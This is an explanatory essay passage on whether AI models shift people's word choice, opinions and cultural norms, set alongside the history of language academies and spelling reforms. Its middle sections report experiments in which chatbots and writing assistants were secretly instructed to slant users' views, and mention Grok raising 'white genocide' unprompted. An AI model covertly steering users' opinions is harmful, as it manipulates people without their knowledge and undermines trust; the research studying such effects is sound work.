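How far one developer can move usage depends on how often other developers' models use the same variant. People read text from several companies' models, and the rate they respond to is an average weighted by how much they read from each. Suppose again that preferences are fixed, and that one developer supplies 30% of the model text people read and keeps its model using the variant 60% of the time. People settle at 25%, as before, if rivals' models also use it 60% of the time, but at only 12.4% if those models never use it.

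The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. Answers from different models to the same request had average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Some even shared exact wording. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

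These scores are less striking next to a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these answers was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the bottom of the range for different models. There was still some repetition, as answers from the same model exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas.

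Neither group knows how similar people's answers would be. People have long compared time to a river, so models that do it may only be reproducing ordinary usage. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small pilot, but suspected that models had written most of them.

Similarity of meaning is also only indirect evidence about wording, and the results of direct comparisons are more mixed. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models write 1.1 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, but in no more than 2% of those by any other model. Models can therefore share one favourite word and differ sharply on another, although poetry may exaggerate such habits.

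Consistent differences of this kind make models easy to tell apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and relied largely on how often each model used particular words. The models could still share much of their vocabulary, since a classifier needs only a few reliable differences. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that when models explained statistics problems, the wording was only modestly more similar between models from the same company than between models from different companies.

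Some rival companies' models are about as similar as two versions of one company's model. Juzek compared rankings of the words that models overuse in news writing and found that GPT-4.1 mini was practically as close to Claude Haiku as to OpenAI's older GPT-4. Its correlation with GPT-4 was 0.86, although that comparison used fewer sentences. GPT-4.1 mini was closer to GPT-4o, at 0.96, and much further from Gemini.

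When most models favour a word, such as "emphasize", people can encounter it in text from several companies' models, even if no company chose to promote it. A company that deliberately promotes a word is more likely to be doing so alone, unless companies coordinate or copy each other. The word then reaches people mainly through the share of their reading that comes from that company's models.

Developers may copy one another unintentionally. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and training on other models' output could explain the similarity, though they tested neither. In the equations, if the rivals with 70% of the reading neither favour nor avoid the variant but retrain on public usage, its use settles at about 16% among both people and the rivals' models. Those companies would then be passing on part of a competitor's choice, probably without knowing that anyone had made it.

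## Whether moral and political norms travel the same way

Models can change people's opinions for a while, but there is little evidence that they have changed moral or political norms. They have fewer chances to influence political views than word choice, because a model can use a word like "meticulous" in almost any conversation but can argue about the death penalty only when the subject comes up. People also have little reason to resist the word, whereas many have arguments, loyalties and friends behind their political views. Most experiments measure only participants' own opinions, which isn't enough to show a change in norms, because norms also depend on what people expect of others.

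### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3 and could accept them word by word. GPT-3 had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the position it was slanted towards. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant was slanted in favour of social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Opinions moved by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Haste explains some of the effect on the writing, but the effect also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences. Few people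 noticed the slant, and even among those whose assistant was slanted against their own view, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

The researchers deliberately chose a strong slant and a topic on which few people have fixed views. They also asked participants about their earlier opinions only at the end, so the assistant had slightly influenced those answers.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published a larger study in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote unaided. People who only read a list of the assistant's arguments moved less. The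 shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions, although they were not a random group.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side among people who had its help, but did not move among those who wrote unaided. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

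*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason why warnings fail. Writers who see suggestions stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and elaborate on the suggested ones. A warning may make them more suspicious of a suggestion, but it doesn't supply the ideas they would otherwise have had. People may also adjust their opinions to match what they have just written. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism.

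### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In these experiments, everybody had to write about a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group used a version instructed to argue quietly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

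Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale, similar to the shift Williams-Ceci and colleagues found. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated effect was 1 percentage point for the quiet persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

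One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The quiet chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity explains only part of the difference, since the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who encountered the argument because of the instructions. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Many were weeks old by the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately.

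That difference in timing matters because persuasion fades. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable to it or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about a tenth of it would remain after three months. However, both estimates are imprecise, and the decline might level off.

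| Source | What people did | When the researchers measured opinions | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote one post with a slanted assistant | Same session | About 0.2 standard deviations |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in Dolan | Wrote one essay with a slanted assistant | After the essay | Nearly half a point out of five |
| Velez and colleagues | Had one openly persuasive conversation | Immediately | 0.36 standard deviations |
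| Velez and colleagues | Discussed social media with a favourable chatbot | Three weeks later | 0.101 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | Used a quietly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks | At the end | 0.034 standard deviations |

A lasting change would require people to keep encountering the argument or to start passing it on to one another. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew with repeated mentions, and nobody measured whether participants persuaded their friends.

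Pushing harder would be risky for a company. Users of the quiet chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. In May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, people noticed almost at once. A company might persuade users more effectively by training persuasion into the model, which Velez and colleagues did not try. They chose basic income as their topic because few Americans have firm views on it, so they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

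### Changes in manner and meaning

Some norms, such as how confident, angry or personal a writer should sound, come up in every piece of writing, just as word choice does. Models affect these norms even when nobody has deliberately biased the models.

In a study by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote its own version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit it. People edited only 23% of these versions and preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who did not know which was which rated people as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8) and more optimistic (9.6), but less angry (3.7), when reading the model's version rather than the person's own paragraph.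 On most measures, ratings based on the model's versions also varied less from person to person.

These results bear more directly on norms than the persuasion experiments do, because people judge what is normal partly by what others appear to think. If enough political writing passes through models, readers could come to believe that other people's opinions are firmer than they really are. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek shifted impressions in the same direction, so rival companies' models would be unlikely to cancel out each other's effects.

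Writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, but warning them did not change what they accepted. Telling the model to preserve their position did not help either. The researchers then trained reward models on readers' ratings and used them to pick whichever of several drafts was closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity by 54.6%, but writers preferred the model's version 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. The chosen drafts also lost some of the confidence and clarity that writers had liked. A developer that trains on users' preferences therefore has a reason to leave the extremity in.

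Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Essays in which the chatbot wrote much of the text were 69% more likely to stay neutral than unaided essays. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a firm view may have relied on it most. The two findings are also compatible, since Röttger's writers gave the model a position to develop, and a chatbot may hedge when given an open question.

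Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. The students' own revisions changed the essays slightly and in many directions, but the models' revisions all moved them in much the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits and that America was perhaps not ready for such cars. After Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the essay said that America should wait until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The size of the shift is uncertain because the measure of meaning also responds to wording, and because the models had seen an expert's comments on each essay, some of which asked for changes of substance. But edits like this one clearly change an essay's meaning.

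The same researchers compared 18,000 peer reviews for a leading machine learning conference, using papers with one review by a person and one that a detector attributed entirely to a model. The model reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. (The "full point higher" in the paper's abstract contradicts its own results.) Model reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility, while human reviews more often commented on clarity and relevance.

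Authors who want to be published have to meet reviewers' criteria, so a field's standards could change without any reviewer changing their mind. So far, the comparison shows only that models and people review differently, not that authors have adapted or that human reviewers have adopted the models' criteria.

### Writing towards the West

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied a change in cultural norms that nobody had requested. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

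With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. Suggestions moved Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations towards Americans' unaided style, and Americans' essays 0.12 towards Indians' unaided style. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 82.9% of emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them, so the change went beyond naming different foods. For example, unaided essays about Diwali described worship of the goddess Laxmi, while aided ones tended to mention lights, sweets and family gatherings.

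Grammar correction does not seem to explain the convergence, since suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indian participants' grammatical errors. But the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-values imply, because the researchers treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent when only a few dozen people in each group had written them. Some differences in content were also small. For example, 3 of 24 Indians chose Christmas as their favourite festival without suggestions, compared with 5 of 36 with them. The experiment did not follow participants after they wrote the essays, so it cannot show whether the suggestions changed their later writing or their views of Diwali.

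### The lock-in hypothesis

If models and people keep learning opinions from each other, a society might get stuck on a false or harmful belief. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, *n* people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each gathers evidence, tells a chatbot what they believe, and hears back a combination of everyone's beliefs. The people and the chatbot each treat what they hear from the other as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said themselves.

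Let *v* be the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief and *w* the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. Every two rounds, the repetition multiplies everybody's confidence by about *n* × *v* × *w*, and the group locks in to a false answer if:

*n* × *v* × *w* > 1

Above this threshold, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early mistakes outweigh anything people observe later. With 100 people, lock-in occurs once *v* and *w* are both above 0.1. In Thejaswi and colleagues' equations, by contrast, people's own preferences pull usage back.

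The result depends heavily on how trust changes as the group grows. With a million people, weights of just over one in a thousand would be enough. But if the chatbot averages its users' beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, *v* is 1/*n* and the condition becomes *w* > 1, so people must trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. This variation is not in the paper, but Qiu and colleagues do note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group.

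They also simulated the loop in text. A small OpenAI model played 100 people with differing opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read all their opinions and reported a combined view. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But some convergence was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had instructed the simulated people to consult and trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence.

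Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations on a site that offered access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of three version changes, as the hypothesis predicts if new versions had learned from recent users. But when the researchers followed the most active users individually, the fall was statistically significant on only two of six measures.

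People might also use a new version for different tasks, and what they type into a chatbot is a poor record of what they believe. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments. Even if they are right, lock-in would not amount to steering, because a developer could help entrench a belief without having chosen it. Which belief prevails depends on early errors and on what users already thought.

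### Writing values into a model

Developers try to choose their models' values. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how its models should behave and says they should not steer users towards an agenda of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says it should be even-handed on political questions and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Both companies therefore state that they aim to avoid steering on contested politics. But these documents still contain many value judgements, including about which questions count as contested, and publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it.

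In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) report some success in getting values to carry over to new situations. Working with older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a very different task, a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

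In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if teaching a model the reasons for good conduct works better than giving it examples to copy, but developers cannot count on either method. The goblin habit caused the opposite problem by spreading too widely.

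Governments also set requirements for the values in model output. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public-facing services to uphold "core socialist values". Technical requirements from 2024 call for providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those they sample. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that models should not favour.

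The Chinese rules cover every public chatbot in the country, so they can prevent rivals from diluting the required values. The American order covers only federal purchases, though a company may find it simpler to train one model for all its customers. Both concern what models write, and their effect on what citizens come to think is a separate question. The experiments tested nothing like a rule that applies to every chatbot for years.

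### Who should choose the default

Developers can reasonably say they have to choose something. A model that completes "My favourite food is" must suggest pizza, biryani or some other food, or say nothing. But leaving the choice to the training data does not make it neutral. When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it defaulted to Western suggestions whether or not they instructed it to give American ones.

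Critics can accept all this and still object that nobody elected the companies to choose for hundreds of millions of people. Models need some default, but that doesn't settle who should choose it. Jakesch and colleagues cite evidence that people who develop AI systems hold different values from the wider public. In 2023 Anthropic tried a more democratic method. It asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. But even a perfectly representative sample of Americans has no obvious authority over how a model describes Diwali to Indians.

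Companies might answer that users consent by choosing a product and can leave if they dislike its values. This argument has some force against blatant propaganda, as the reaction to Grok suggests, but it is much weaker against influence that people do not notice. Writers in Röttger's study also kept preferring the model's text even after being warned about effects they disliked.

Publishing the rules would at least let outsiders compare a model's answers with its developer's promises. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where independent auditors could detect it. Auditing should work well for a slant on basic income, because an auditor can ask about it directly. A model's tendency to leave the goddess out of Diwali is harder to detect, unless the auditor already knows that she belongs there.

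## What language academies have changed

Public bodies were choosing standard forms for languages centuries before AI companies began to. The record of language academies suggests that an authority can change spelling within a few years if publishers and schools apply its rules. Academies have had less success with vocabulary, and there is little sign that official rules have changed spoken grammar.

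### What academies do

The Académie française dates from 1635 and the Real Academia Española, or Royal Spanish Academy, from 1713; English has no equivalent. Both academies publish dictionaries. The Spanish academy has also issued spelling rules since 1741 and grammars since 1771, and it now works with 22 other academies, most of them in Latin America.

Academies rely on others to apply their rules, so government backing matters. A royal decree made the Spanish academy's spelling official in Spain in 1844. In France, expert committees propose French terms for new things, mostly to replace English ones, and each term needs the Académie's approval. Once the government publishes a term in its official gazette, state services must use it, but everyone else may ignore it.

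Quebec's language office, a government agency, has wider powers. *La terminologie de référence au service de la langue française au Québec* (Saint, 2013) describes how a 1977 law made French the normal language of work and business there. Companies with 50 or more employees must go through a programme to switch to French, and the office can act on complaints. The law also requires businesses to use the office's official terms.

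### Two centuries of spelling in books

Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, tracked 2,541 pairs of competing forms in English and Spanish books published between 1800 and 2008. They classified the changes as driven by a formal institution, an informal authority or neither.

One study tracked 23 words whose spelling the Spanish academy changed, such as *quando* ("when"), which became *cuando*. Use of the old spelling fell sharply within a few years of each reform. The switch took about as long in 1815 as in 1954, although the sample contains 59 books from 1815 and 2,774 from 1954. The academy's spelling had no legal force in 1815, so printers apparently adopted it voluntarily.

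American dictionaries and spelling reformers were the informal authorities. They promoted 900 spellings, such as "center", but couldn't require anyone to use them. These spellings took over gradually and at very different times. "Behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours". A dictionary's ruling doesn't easily explain that gap, because it applies to both the singular and the plural.

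Most of the unregulated changes concern the Spanish past subjunctive, which has two equivalent endings, so a form of "hang" can be either *colgara* or *colgase*. Across 1,571 verbs, writers chose the *-se* ending about 80% of the time at the start of the nineteenth century and about 20% of the time two hundred years later. The academy accepts both endings, and linguists have not agreed on why *-ra* became more common.

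Amato and colleagues fitted one model to all these changes. Let *n* be the new form's current share and *c* the fraction of writers who are committed to one form whatever anyone else does. The other writers follow the institution with probability *γ*, and otherwise copy existing text, using each form as often as it already occurs:

next year's share = (1 − *c*) × [(1 − *γ*) × *n* + *γ* × *E*] + *c* × *K*

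*E* is 1 if the institution supports the new form and ½ if it is neutral. *K* is 1 if the committed writers use the new form and 0 if they use the old one. Without committed writers, an officially supported spelling rises from 50% to 60% in a year if *γ* is 0.2, but only to 51% if *γ* is 0.02.

Amato and colleagues estimated these values for the Spanish academy and for American spelling. The last column of the table, calculated from their estimates, gives the time it takes a form to move halfway from its current share to the share at which it would settle.

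| Change | Authority | *γ* | Years to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Spanish spellings | Spanish academy | 0.2 | 3 |
| 900 American spellings | Dictionaries and reformers | 0.02 | 30 |
| *Solo* to *sólo* ("only") | Classed as unregulated | 0.003 | 30 |
| *-se* to *-ra* in 1,571 verbs | None | Almost 0 | 140 |
| 46 American words replacing British ones, such as "garbage" for "rubbish" | None | Almost 0 | 350 |

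*Sólo* doesn't fit the pattern well. It spread as fast as the American spellings, which the model attributes to a committed 2% of writers. Calling it unregulated is also doubtful, because the academy added the accented spelling to its dictionary in 1956. In 2010 the academy advised writers to drop the accent, but many well-known authors refused. In 2023 it conceded that writers could use the accent where they thought the word would otherwise be ambiguous.

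The gap between 3 years and 30 is large enough to be convincing, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Amato and colleagues included only changes that happened, so their results can't show how often an academy's rulings fail. The 23 Spanish spellings come from just four reforms, and 13 of them come from a single rule that replaced *q* with *c*. The researchers also aligned the Spanish words by the date of the reform but the American ones by the year each new spelling overtook the old. Every American curve therefore passes 50% in year zero, whether or not a dictionary influenced the change.

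Books are also a partial record. The collection holds about 4% of all books ever printed and gives a bestseller no more weight than a book few people read. Reprints preserve old spellings, so *quando* appears in a 1954 edition of documents about a revolution in 1809. Perhaps most importantly, publishers correct spelling before they print, so a sudden switch in books could mean that a few hundred proofreaders followed the academy while people kept using the old spelling in their personal letters.

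### The accents of 1911

A later analysis gives stronger evidence that the academy caused at least one of these changes. In 1911 it removed the accents from four one-letter words, *á* ("to"), *ó* ("or"), *é* ("and") and *ú* (another form of "or"). Guerrero Montero and Blythe (2023), in *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model*, estimated the strength of selection on the accented forms between 1850 and 2000. Their measure, *s*, describes how the odds of a form change each year:

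next year's odds = this year's odds × e^*s*

Their method also allows for random drift and looks for years in which *s* changed abruptly. To decide whether a break was real, they compared it with breaks that appear by chance in simulated histories with constant selection. The method found breaks in 1910 and 1920 without using the date of the reform.

Before 1910, *s* was −0.002, so the odds of an accented form fell by about 0.2% a year. Between 1910 and 1920, *s* was −0.45, a fall of 36% a year. After 1920, it was −0.013, probably because so few accented forms were left that people no longer had opinions about them. The odds of the *-ra* ending rose by roughly 2% a year throughout, with no significant break.

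The accented forms were therefore stable until the academy ruled against them, and writers then stopped using them within a decade. The ruling very probably caused the change. But dropping an accent from a one-letter word is among the easiest language reforms, since it changes neither the meaning nor the pronunciation.

### Official words

The French state's most famous successes with computing terms are *ordinateur* ("computer") and *logiciel* ("software"), though it was only partly responsible for *ordinateur*. Jacques Perret, a Latin scholar, suggested that word in 1955 when IBM's French subsidiary asked him what to call its new machines, and it was already well established when the government made it official. *Logiciel* came out of French government computing circles around 1970, when few people had yet needed a word for software.

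In the early 1990s, the government's language service commissioned a survey of its official computing terms. Gouadec, in *Implantation des termes officiels de l'informatique*, reports that people used 132 of the 136 terms in their official sense. *Ordinateur* and *logiciel* were among the most frequently used. *Facsim* never appeared, and *bogue* and *mémoire vive* were not readily replacing "bug" and "RAM".

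A term can appear in print without being widely known. Gouadec asked people who worked with computers, or were training to, what the official French terms meant, and they gave an acceptable definition only 23% of the time. When he gave them a definition and asked for the word, they answered with the official term 12% of the time, another French term 33% of the time and an English one 29% of the time.

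Comparing France with Quebec should show whether stronger legal powers help. In *L'impact sur l'usage des recommandations officielles de la France et du Québec*, Saint (2013) counted how often the French and Quebec web pages of computer companies such as Apple, Dell and Microsoft used official terms and their rivals for 15 concepts related to computer accessories. The official terms had an average share of 77% in Quebec and 51% in France. Saint attributes the difference largely to Quebec's more interventionist policy.

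Based on the counts, a simpler explanation seems to be France's choice of official term for the computer screen. English terms made up only 2% of uses in France. Nearly all the other unofficial terms were French, and all 91 uses of those French words referred to the computer screen. France's official term, *console de visualisation*, appeared on none of the pages, which used *écran* or *moniteur* instead. Quebec had made *écran* its official term. If France had done the same, official terms would have made up about 83% of uses there, a higher share than in Quebec.

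Saint also left out "scanner", because it could be either French or English. The French pages used it 25 times and never used the official *scanneur*. Counting it as English would lower France's adjusted share to about 74%, still close to Quebec's. Each place's sample has about 14,000 words, so none of these figures is precise, but they suggest that choosing a word people already use matters at least as much as having the power to enforce it.

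Other evidence is less encouraging for official terms. Saint cites earlier surveys of fisheries, cars, education and transport in Quebec, in which barely 30% of newly official terms took hold. The language office had already tried to reach workers more directly, with about 100 posters and small bilingual glossaries for trades such as cookery and metalworking, according to *Implantation terminologique*. In *Googling Toubon*, Berthele (2015) compared official terms for telecommunications and sport with English loanwords in French books and found that the official terms had done well only in some specific cases. *Linguistic Preservation in the Digital Age*, a survey of 68 French-speaking computing students, also found that official terms had difficulty competing with English ones.

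An official term can fail because it arrives too late. The French government recommended *mot-dièse* for "hashtag" in January 2013, after people had been using the English word on Twitter for years, and many of them made fun of the new one. Quebec's alternative, *mot-clic*, did somewhat better among Twitter users there, but neither term replaced "hashtag".

Iceland has gone further than France in coining its own words, often by reviving or combining old ones. *Tölva* ("computer") blends the words for "number" and "prophetess", and *sími*, an old word for a thread, now means "telephone". Other coinages failed. Icelanders call a banana *banani*, not *bjúgaldin*, and few call a pizza a *flatbaka*. These are well-known examples, not a systematic sample, so they can't show how often coinages succeed. Iceland is also unusually favourable to coinages because its population is small and many Icelanders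 take pride in avoiding foreign words.

### Grammar

French speakers have two common ways of talking about the future. *Je partirai* ("I will leave") marks it with a verb ending, and *je vais partir* ("I am going to leave") uses the verb "go". *Prescription vs. praxis* (Poplack and Dion, 2009) compared what grammarians had written about these forms since the sixteenth century with recordings of how people spoke in Quebec and the Ottawa region. The oldest recordings are of people born in the nineteenth century.

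Grammarians generally assumed that each form had its own meaning, such as a near or a distant future, but they disagreed about what the meanings were. In the speech that Poplack and Dion studied, the choice depended mainly on whether the sentence was negative, which the grammars had overlooked. Speakers kept the verb ending in negative sentences and increasingly used "go" everywhere else. *Long tail of language change* cites their finding that the ending had a 36% share in affirmative clauses in late nineteenth-century Quebec and describes its steady replacement since.

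This is good evidence that the grammars neither described speech accurately nor stopped it changing. It is weaker evidence that a grammar rule can't work, because people could hardly have followed such inconsistent advice. Poplack and Turpin (1999), in *O futur tem futuro no francês (canadense)?*, note that linguists also disagree about what each form conveys. According to *Le rapport entre changement et acquisition*, many descriptions do agree that the form with "go" connects a future event to the present. But a speaker would struggle to apply even that as a rule in the middle of a conversation.

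Most of these grammars were also the work of individuals. The Académie française has published only one grammar, in 1932. So the comparison tests the effect of a long tradition of prescription more than the power of an academy.

Norms may also affect individuals. When researchers recorded the same people in Quebec years apart, a substantial number had started to use the verb ending more, against the trend in the community. People may prefer the more formal option as they get older. If so, the norm still influenced their speech somewhat, but not enough to reverse the overall change.

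### Changing usage or approving it

A common objection to crediting academies with any of this is that they often approve changes already under way. The evidence for this objection is strongest for vocabulary. Gouadec found that the official computing terms that succeeded completely were words people already used before the state approved them. The same pattern appears in French newspapers between 2000 and 2017 for 54 terms in computing, entertainment and telecommunications. An official recommendation made a difference only when the term was already in use.

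The objection also applies to some spellings. The new spellings that Amato and colleagues studied already had an average share of 42% in the year of a reform. Some of that may come from books printed later that year that already followed the new rule, but many writers had probably adopted the new spelling beforehand. The accents of 1911 are the best counterexample, because selection against them was close to zero until the reform.

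An academy can speed up the spread of an existing form by approving it. It can also end a period in which two competing forms are both acceptable, which may be most of what people want from a spelling authority. This is much less power than being able to choose any form it likes.

Spelling is easier to change than vocabulary or grammar, partly because a proofreader with a list can correct every *quando* in a manuscript without asking what the author meant. People choose technical terms in meetings and phone calls, where nobody corrects them, and the English word is often in use before the French one. Of the people Gouadec questioned, 61% said that English terms came with the hardware and software. They thought the most useful remedy would be to create French terms as soon as the English ones appeared.

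Grammar is even harder to change because speakers are mostly unaware of the choices they make. An academy has to turn a pattern into a rule that people can learn and remember. A chatbot could use the *-ra* ending for every Spanish past subjunctive without stating a rule, though people might not copy it in speech.

### Academies and AI companies

Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the study by Amato and colleagues, has applied its three categories to norms for using AI. According to *Social norm change*, he argues that regulating AI is crucial and considers how such norms might come from a formal authority, an informal one or users themselves. A chatbot company counts as an informal authority, like a dictionary publisher, because it has no legal power over anyone's wording. An academy that works with such a company could combine its own standing with the company's reach.

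In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the Spanish academy launched a project called LEIA, short for *Lengua Española e Inteligencia Artificial* ("Spanish Language and Artificial Intelligence"). Telefónica, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook agreed to use the academy's dictionary, grammar and spelling rules in products such as voice assistants, word processors and search engines. There seem to be no published figures on whether this has made the companies' products follow the academy's rules more closely or affected how their users write.

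Researchers could fairly easily test whether the academy influences AI models, because its rulings have dates. It presented a new edition of its dictionary on 30 October 2026, for example. Researchers could measure how soon each company's models adopt the new entries and compare them with newspapers and with models from companies that have no agreement with the academy. They would need to allow for words that were spreading before the academy listed them.

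Iceland's project with OpenAI addressed the more basic problem that early models wrote poor Icelandic. The government and Miðeind, a local language technology company, announced the project in 2023. Miðeind had previously trained GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. For GPT-4, about 40 volunteers judged the model's answers, and OpenAI used their judgements in preference learning. The project's main aim was to let Icelanders use the technology without switching to English.

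Later models write better Icelandic, but they have improved in most other languages too, so it is hard to say how much the volunteers contributed. No one has published a measurement of whether Icelanders have changed their own wording. If the project achieves its goal, the main effect may be that people keep writing in Icelandic, which word counts within Icelandic text would not show.

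## Script and spelling reforms that took hold and that failed

Governments can change spelling more directly than academies can, because they run schools and offices and can often tell publishers what to print, but their reforms don't always take hold. The Turkish government replaced an alphabet in less than five months, while French officials have been recommending new spellings for about 2,000 words since 1990 with little effect. Comparisons between reforms from the same country or decade suggest that compulsory use in schools matters most, especially when the old form disappears from new books at the same time. Vocabulary takes much longer to change than spelling does.

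### Turkey's new letters

Until 1928, people wrote Turkish in Arabic letters, with a few Persian additions. Turkish has eight vowels, but writers had only three letters for them. Lewis (1999), in *The Turkish Language Reform*, gives a spelling that could mean "great", "dead", "married" or "courtyard".

From 1913, Enver Pasha, the Ottoman war minister, had his ministry write the letters of Ottoman Turkish separately and add signs for the vowels. Everyone else kept the ordinary script, so officers had to work with both. At one point the deputy chief of staff wanted two copies of every document, one in the ordinary script to read and one in Enver's to sign. The experiment did not outlast the First World War.

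Mustafa Kemal, later called Atatürk, learned from the failure of Enver's alphabet. In 1928, as Turkey's president, he heard two proposals for introducing Latin letters, over five or fifteen years. Schools would teach both scripts at first, and newspapers would gradually print more in the new one. Kemal replied that the change would happen in three months or not at all. He said that if newspapers kept even half a column in the old script, everyone would read only that part, and the first war or crisis would end the new alphabet as it had Enver's.

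Mustafa Kemal Atatürk presented Turkey's new Latin letters to a crowd in Istanbul on 9 August 1928, and the government tested all its officials on them in October. Parliament didn't pass the alphabet law until 1 November. The law banned schoolbooks in the old script and required newspapers to switch in December and publishers of new books in January. From June 1929, citizens had to use the new letters when they wrote to a government office. As its one concession, the law let people use the old script as a kind of shorthand in their records for another year.

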